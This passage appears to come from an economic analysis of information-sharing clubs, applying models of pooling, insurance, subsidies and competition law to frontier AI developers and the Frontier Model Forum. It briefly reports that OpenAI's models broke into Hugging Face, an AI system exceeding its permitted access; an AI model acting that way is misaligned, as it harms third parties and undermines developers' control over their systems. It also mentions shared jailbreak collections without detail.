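In their model, members share as much as would be best for the group, but each protects itself too little because the others pay most of its losses. In a club of ten, a firm that spent $1 million to prevent $3 million of expected losses would save only $300,000 on its premium, so it won't spend the money. This poor protection also explains much of the apparent success in sharing. Each member counts only a tenth of the benefit when it shares something, but the information is about ten times as valuable to its partners because they are poorly protected. The scheme therefore rewards sharing but discourages the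 work that produces findings.

Insurance also sends money to the wrong members. An equal premium is a bad deal for a small firm, which has less to lose than the average member. Liu and colleagues would therefore have large firms pay small ones half the difference between their expected losses without insurance. If a large firm expected to lose $10 million and a small one $2 million, the transfer would be $4 million. This would persuade both to join, since large firms gain the most from the insurance. But a leader with many findings and large assets would have to pay the firms it was helping.

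Liu and colleagues tested the plan by simulating breaches at 100 firms of about the same size. The simulation assumed that insured members shared what they learned from their losses, so it shows what sharing might achieve but not whether firms would share. It also doesn't show what would happen in an unequal club.

### A smaller club for large firms

The largest member may care more about who its partners are than about payment. In a club of firms about as capable as itself, it can learn more from each partner and faces fewer possible leaks. In 2016, for example, eight large American banks formed their own body, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center. Informal groups can work similarly. The Congressional Research Service notes that industry sharing centres generally can't stop a member from receiving information without contributing any, while an informal network can exclude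 members that only take.

In the pooling example, a leader that found 80 of 100 flaws learned of about 19 more from ten small members. It would learn of about 17 from two larger partners that each found 60 flaws independently. The leader would get nearly the same benefit while trusting two firms instead of ten. An inner club therefore compensates the leader for sharing by increasing what it learns. It can also encourage research if a firm that stops contributing findings loses its place.

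An inner club harms the firms left outside, because they no longer hear about the flaws it finds and the rest of the larger club has less to offer them. An American sharing centre for the food industry closed because too little information was passing through it. The inner club could limit the damage by sending outsiders a short warning and keeping the details for its members, but the outsiders would then have to work out the repair themselves.

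Small members can join forces. In the Atlantis example, two Littles acting as one would value each unit of defence at 12 − q, as Big does, so Big would no longer be the only one willing to buy 8 units. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended a union of NATO's smaller members for this reason and thought it would serve American interests. Small AI developers could do something similar with a joint testing laboratory, which would also give the leader a partner it could learn from.

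### Giving members back what they put in

Some clubs make access depend on contribution. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects chip makers' sales figures, provides its services on a "give and take basis", according to WSTS's *Membership*. The rule is easy to apply there because every chip maker always has sales to report.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) worked out the limits of such a rule in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together, usually without sharing their raw data. If everyone receives the full model whatever they contribute, only the member that can collect data most cheaply does so, and it collects no more than it would have alone. The others collect none because they already benefit from as much data as they would pay to collect.

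One solution is to give each member a model whose accuracy depends on its contribution. Suppose a carmaker working alone would record 100 hours of driving at $1,000 an hour. The resulting model would be worth $300,000 to it, for a net gain of $200,000. The club gives the carmaker no extra benefit for those 100 hours, since it would have recorded them anyway. For each additional hour, the club improves the carmaker's model enough to add slightly more than $1,000 to its value, so the carmaker keeps recording. It stops when it has the best model that everyone's data can produce, perhaps at 250 hours.

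Under one standard formula linking data to accuracy, each member of a club of three or more identical firms collects at least one and a half times as much data as it would alone, and up to about three times as much in a very large club. The club can also take on a problem that no member could afford to solve alone. Every member receives the full model, so the club never has to carry out its threat to provide a less accurate one.

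This strongly encourages members to produce data, but it doesn't compensate them. After 250 hours, the carmaker's model is worth $450,000 and has cost it $250,000, so its net gain is still $200,000. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no member's net gain changes, because the mechanism uses the whole benefit of cooperation to get more data. The people who use the models benefit, but a leader would lose if rivals with equally good models took some of its customers, which the mechanism does not account for. A club could leave its members better off by offering more accuracy for each hour, but it would then collect less data.

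The method also assumes that the club knows what data costs each member and that every piece of data is equally useful. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) drops the second assumption, since members usually care most about results on their own kind of data. Finding the cheapest set of contributions then becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Safety findings vary at least as much as data does. The method would also give weaker protection to a small developer that had nothing to contribute.

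Other formulas protect the leader's position instead of rewarding its effort. Colin-Mourre and colleagues proposed one that keeps firms' relative market shares unchanged. The amount of data each firm receives doesn't depend on how strongly customers respond to quality, so firms can agree on the division even if they disagree about that response. The formula starts from the data firms already have, so it gives them a reason to share but no direct reason to collect more. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which firms negotiate a limit on how much market share any of them may lose.

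### Public money

A government could pay Little's share of the cost. If it covered a third of every unit, Big would buy 9.33 units and have a net gain of 43.6, the same as under the 2 to 1 split, but Little would pay nothing and taxpayers would pay 12.4. Subsidizing only the units beyond the 8 that Big would have bought anyway would cost just 1.8. Big would still buy 9.33 units, but its net gain would rise by only 0.9, so the cheaper subsidy would fund the extra units while hardly compensating Big.

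A government that funds AI research seldom knows what a developer would have done without help, so it may pay for work that would have happened anyway. It could still get something for the money by requiring the developer to share the results. The requirement should specify what must be shared, since the developer might otherwise publish a summary and keep the useful details to itself.

The case for public money is clearest where a company gets only a small part of the benefit. Gekker and colleagues use RAND's scale of security levels to estimate what AI developers can achieve with their own funds. They think a developer could protect itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year and highly sophisticated ones within two or three. Protection against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and need government support. Theft by a hostile state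 would harm many people besides the developer's shareholders, so the developer has too little reason to pay to prevent it.

The paper suggests direct funding for shared security facilities, tax relief, and government contracts for companies that reach a verified level of security. Several of its authors work for the testing vendor Irregular, which could profit from such programmes. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The argument that companies will underpay for public benefits is standard, but the estimates of what they could afford deserve more caution.

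### Legal protection and credit with regulators

Legal protection reduces a member's loss from sharing information rather than paying it to share. Bills before the US Congress in 2015 would have shielded companies from most lawsuits over sharing information about cyberattacks, with exceptions for cases such as wilful misconduct. They would also have established that such sharing does not in itself violate competition law. The Justice Department had already issued similar guidance, but some companies still worried about being sued.

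This kind of protection costs taxpayers little, and it should help a leader more than other members because the leader has more to disclose. However, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that only the bills' provisions on competition law addressed companies' competitive reasons for staying silent. Those reasons accounted for most of the leader's $150 million loss in the example at the start. Immunity from lawsuits would also give the leader little reason to look for more flaws, beyond making it less risky to find them.

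The bills also barred the federal government from demanding information in return for its own. This made it easier for small companies to take part, but it meant the government could not threaten to exclude companies that shared nothing.

Regulators could reward sharing more directly. Gekker and colleagues propose incentives that include a safe harbour for companies that follow verified good practice and permission to release products once they meet security targets. A regulator could similarly give faster reviews to developers with a good record of warning others. For a company waiting to launch a product, saving a few weeks might be worth more than any fee a club could pay.

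A regulator sees only what the developer chooses to share. A leading developer could build a good record by steadily reporting minor flaws while withholding the discovery that would help its rivals most. The developer would also want assurance that its reports would not later become evidence against it. The 2015 bills dealt with part of this problem by limiting the use of shared information to cybersecurity and certain serious crimes.

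## What frontier AI developers share and which view fits them

The leading AI developers already have an information club, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A "frontier" model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Forum publishes an outline of its sharing rules but not what each member contributes, so the evidence about its largest members comes mostly from a few episodes in 2025 and 2026.

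### An information club with six members

Amazon and Microsoft are far richer than Anthropic and OpenAI and earn most of their money from products other than AI. An accident that turned the public against AI would hurt all six members, but it could ruin Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell little else.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. For membership, the forum counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Because this test concerns a firm's products, a small laboratory that was excellent at finding flaws but built no large models would not pass it.

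In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of finding. The first is flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data. The second is threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. Reporting these capabilities probably does a developer the most commercial harm, because a warning about an unreleased model also shows rivals how advanced it is.

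The agreement limits what recipients may do with a finding. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including testing models, detecting threats and repairing a company's own systems. Another permitted use is training a model to correct a known safety weakness, which can also make the model easier to sell. The limits reduce a leader's loss from sharing if the other members obey them. But an engineer who has read a rival's finding can't easily forget it when designing the next product. The Forum also has not published the agreement or explained how it would deal with a breach.

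In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It says that shared information led to concrete improvements across member firms, and plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of findings or shows which members sent them and which learned something new, so one developer could have supplied nearly everything.

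The Forum's finances are also only partly public. Its operating revenue, which comes from members' fees, was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum has not published a fee scale, so outsiders can't tell whether larger firms pay more. If all six members had paid the same in 2025, each would have paid about $500,000. Even the whole $3 million would be only a tenth of the compensation the leader needed in the example that introduced the sharing rule. Each member has one seat on the board, so the leader doesn't visibly get extra votes either.

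The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, with support from its four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund has awarded about $4 million to 12 recipients and $5.2 million to another 11. One project produced a test of whether AI models can help solve practical problems in virus research, and developers' safety teams can now use it. Such research gives members new findings without requiring them to share their own. But the fund is small compared with SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, which in an average year spent more than ten times the fund's total.

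### Rivals that copy models

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this kind of copying, known as *adversarial distillation*, a company trains its own model on the answers of a strong model, in breach of the developer's terms of service.

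The copying is a commercial threat and can also endanger the public. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole is the Forum's executive director, and the Forum's members would lose business to the copies, but the safety concern is plausible whatever their motives.

A leader has a reason to warn the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three companies would lose $60 million in sales if any one of their models were copied. If OpenAI blocks a copier's accounts and tells nobody, the copier can move to Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI may lose the $60 million anyway. If a warning halves the chance that the copier succeeds, it is worth up to $30 million to OpenAI. The companies are in a weakest-link situation, because a copier can succeed if any one of them is careless.

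The companies lose little by sharing. A list of suspicious accounts doesn't help a rival build a better model, and admitting the problem wasn't embarrassing, since all three companies had publicly warned about distillation in February. The episode therefore fits the view that a leader gains by sharing. But the three companies are similar victims with a common competitor, so their cooperation is poor evidence of what a leader would do for a much weaker member. Leaders that share only findings their rivals can't use against them would also be expected to cooperate here.

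### The planned standards body

The same three companies also want to set common safety standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before entering the American market.

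In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a body to set AI safety standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). By late September, the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

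According to 李's Chinese-language summary of the reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders had not decided who could join.

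A smaller developer might therefore have to follow rules that it had no part in writing. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies and so has an interest in opposing them, but the cost of certification could be a real problem. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that the leaders already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex process, which startups would find much harder. If certifying a model cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it, and one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

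The plan fits the view that leaders gain by sharing, because they get control over the rules in return. It also partly fits the view that the largest members support the rest. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, and a test that stopped a careless developer from releasing a dangerous model would protect companies that had paid nothing. The content of the standards would help show which explanation is right. If leaders mainly wanted protection, they would accept tests that their own models might fail, and might pay for small developers to take them. Leaders mainly seeking an advantage would choose tests they already passed and charge everyone the same price.

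So far the plan is weak evidence about whether developers share findings. Its rules on incidents might lead developers to tell one another about accidents, but the reports could go only to the new body. According to 李, the White House told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, so they did not start the project entirely by themselves.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

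The most valuable findings that leaders are known to have withheld concern weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had made the discoveries separately, promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

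Rivalry is a poor explanation for withholding the methods, even though doing so looks at first like a leader protecting its advantage. Other companies can protect themselves without knowing the methods by moving to newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly urged everyone to do so. Publishing the methods would help attackers until that change was complete.

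*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the Monday before the joint statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic therefore publicised an attack that criminals could not use, while restricting findings that might have helped them. This suggests that danger influenced its decisions more than commercial secrecy did, although announcing a harmless discovery is also good publicity.

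The two companies may have had little commercial advantage to protect, since both had found weaknesses within months and neither could expect to be the only one that knew for long. They did keep something useful, however, because they know more than outsiders about which systems to fix first, and both brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. It is unclear from their statement whether they gave other developers the details in private.

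The public warning fits the view that leading companies contribute and the rest benefit, since companies that had contributed nothing could act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI also gained protection, because their businesses depend on customers and suppliers with secure systems. But the government's involvement makes it hard to tell what the two companies would have done without it. The director of national intelligence praised such cooperation and reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a White House agreement.

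Limiting the details also caused confusion. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of mixed messages from government and industry, when even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was and cryptocurrency prices plunged. A club could reduce such confusion by giving a few trusted experts enough detail to assess a warning without publishing the method.

### Findings that leaders give to everyone

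Leading firms publish some findings even though their rivals can use them for free. By the time members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025, Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reports on threats involving its models. The Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

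A leader that publishes a finding can no longer withhold it from firms that contribute nothing, and it can't make others follow its example. Publication therefore looks like the clearest case of the largest member providing for the rest, though it can also win the leader customers and recruits. For example, a report on how a company caught criminals misusing its model shows buyers that the company watches for misuse, without telling rivals much about how it trains its models.

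Some recipients don't compete with the leader in AI. Google announced in August 2025 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found and reported 20 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Meserole cites them as evidence that AI is getting better at finding such flaws. The software's maintainers can fix the flaws without becoming better at building AI models, so Google lost little by telling them.

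Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber let trusted defenders use advanced AI to find and repair flaws. Both companies keep control of their models, and a defender who finds the service useful may later pay for it. The programmes also reduce the damage criminals could do with similar models, and such damage would harm the whole industry's reputation. They are better examples of a leader gaining by helping others than of one sacrificing its interests. They don't show that a leader would share a valuable training method with a rival.

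### The dispute over private safety research

Some critics argue that AI companies keep too much of their safety research private. Other developers then repeat the same work, universities can't build on it, and nobody outside can check the companies' claims. The companies have a commercial reason for secrecy when a safety method would also improve their competitors' products.

One reply is that a closed channel makes sharing less risky. A company's lawyers and press office may let its researchers send five other developers a finding that they would never approve for publication. The Forum has proposed something similar for tests of models' biological abilities, with different rules for results that should be public, results that only trusted experts should see, and results that should stay private.

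How much a closed channel helps depends on what causes the loss. In the earlier example, sharing a finding cost the leader $150 million and brought benefits of $120 million before any compensation. Suppose $90 million of the loss came from competitors using the finding, $40 million from bad publicity and $20 million from attackers exploiting the finding. If a closed channel avoided the publicity and the attacks, the loss would fall to $90 million. The leader would share the finding privately as long as the smaller audience reduced the leader's benefits by less than $30 million.

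But if competitors caused $130 million of the loss, the closed channel would not be enough, because the leader's closest competitors are in the club. The reply is therefore strongest for embarrassing flaws and dangerous attacks, and much weaker for safety methods that also improve a product.

A closed channel could reduce what the public learns. A developer that would once have published a flaw might now send it to five rivals and consider that enough. The Forum plans to distribute more safety tools outside its membership, which would limit this problem. But no public figures show whether its members have published less since signing the agreement.

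### Competition law

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking competition law, because they could use the exchange to fix prices or agree to hold back products. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that frontier developers want to work together on safety but fear liability, and that policymakers already have the tools to solve the problem. This fear can discourage sharing even if no court would find against the companies. A cautious lawyer may advise against warning a rival because the lawyer would take the blame for a lawsuit but not for the rival's accident.

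The industry has no shared position on how serious this obstacle is. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition law and export controls. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption to let the three leaders coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible, because a company might think its plans are legal and still want a regulator to confirm it.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By September 2026 the proposal was part of an annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI legislation that year.

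An exemption would remove only the legal part of the loss that sharing causes. If $20 million of the leader's $150 million loss came from legal risk, the exemption would reduce the loss to $130 million. With benefits of $120 million, the leader would still need more than $10 million in compensation to share, down from more than $30 million.

Competition law may also limit what a leader can ask for in return for a finding. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent developers from agreeing to pause their work, so demanding restraint is probably riskier than giving the finding away.

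If members learn how to make their models safer and excluded firms can't, those firms may complain that the club is protecting its members from competition. Admitting more firms would weaken that complaint, but it would also give the leader's findings to more rivals and increase the chance of a leak.

### Duties to report incidents

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between sharing information and reporting incidents. Companies share information continually and mostly by choice, often before anything has gone wrong. They report incidents to an authority, usually because a law or agreement requires it. The Forum argues that near misses and other minor events should generally be left to voluntary sharing, and that companies will share less if taking part in a club means they may have to report incidents.

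Suppose a leading developer would lose $10 million in business by telling the club about a near miss. If the disclosure also created a 20 per cent chance of a $40 million penalty that the leader would otherwise avoid, the expected loss would rise to $18 million. If the leader had more near misses to disclose than a small developer, it would have more to lose.

But a duty to report can also make sharing cheaper. If the law required the leader to report the event and the authority told other developers a month later, silence would delay the news by only a month. Warning them immediately might then cost the leader only $1 million. The Forum's brief stresses how duties could discourage sharing and doesn't discuss this opposite effect. The Forum's members would have to comply with any duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow.

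Meserole wants the government to clarify when it might have to disclose information that companies volunteer. A promise of secrecy would make companies more willing to report to the authority, but their rivals still wouldn't learn of a finding unless the company told them. The authority could avoid this by telling other developers about the danger and how to fix it, without naming the company that reported it.

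### The four terms for a leading developer

For leading AI developers, there are no public estimates of any of the four terms in the sharing rule, but the evidence gives some idea of which terms could be large.

| Term | Available evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | One developer's accident can increase pressure on the others | How much a rival's accident costs the leader, and how far a shared finding reduces the risk |
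| Learning | The Forum reports improvements across its members | How much the leader learned that it didn't already know |
| Compensation | Little money and no extra board seats in the Forum, but possible influence over standards and goodwill from officials | What the influence and goodwill are worth |
| Loss from sharing | The Forum cites fear of penalties, lost advantage and legal liability | The size of the loss for any particular finding |

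Developers could benefit greatly from protection against each other's accidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. The incident also added to the urgency behind the standards body, which would affect other developers. But OpenAI caused this accident itself, so the harm it suffered doesn't show how much it would lose from a rival's accident.

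Learning is harder to judge. OpenAI seemed to learn a modest amount from its 2025 exchange of tests with Anthropic, a near equal. The Forum's account of improvements across its members doesn't show whether the strongest developer benefited as much as the weakest. Its membership rules also exclude many outsiders that might notice what a leader had missed.

The Forum's entire revenue is too small for it to pay a leader much for findings. If a leader loses an advantage by sharing something there, it must expect enough protection, learning or influence to make up for the loss. Members are known to have shared findings such as collections of jailbreaks, but a leader probably loses little by sharing these and so needs little in return. The public record includes no clear case of a leader giving its rivals a commercially valuable training method through the Forum.
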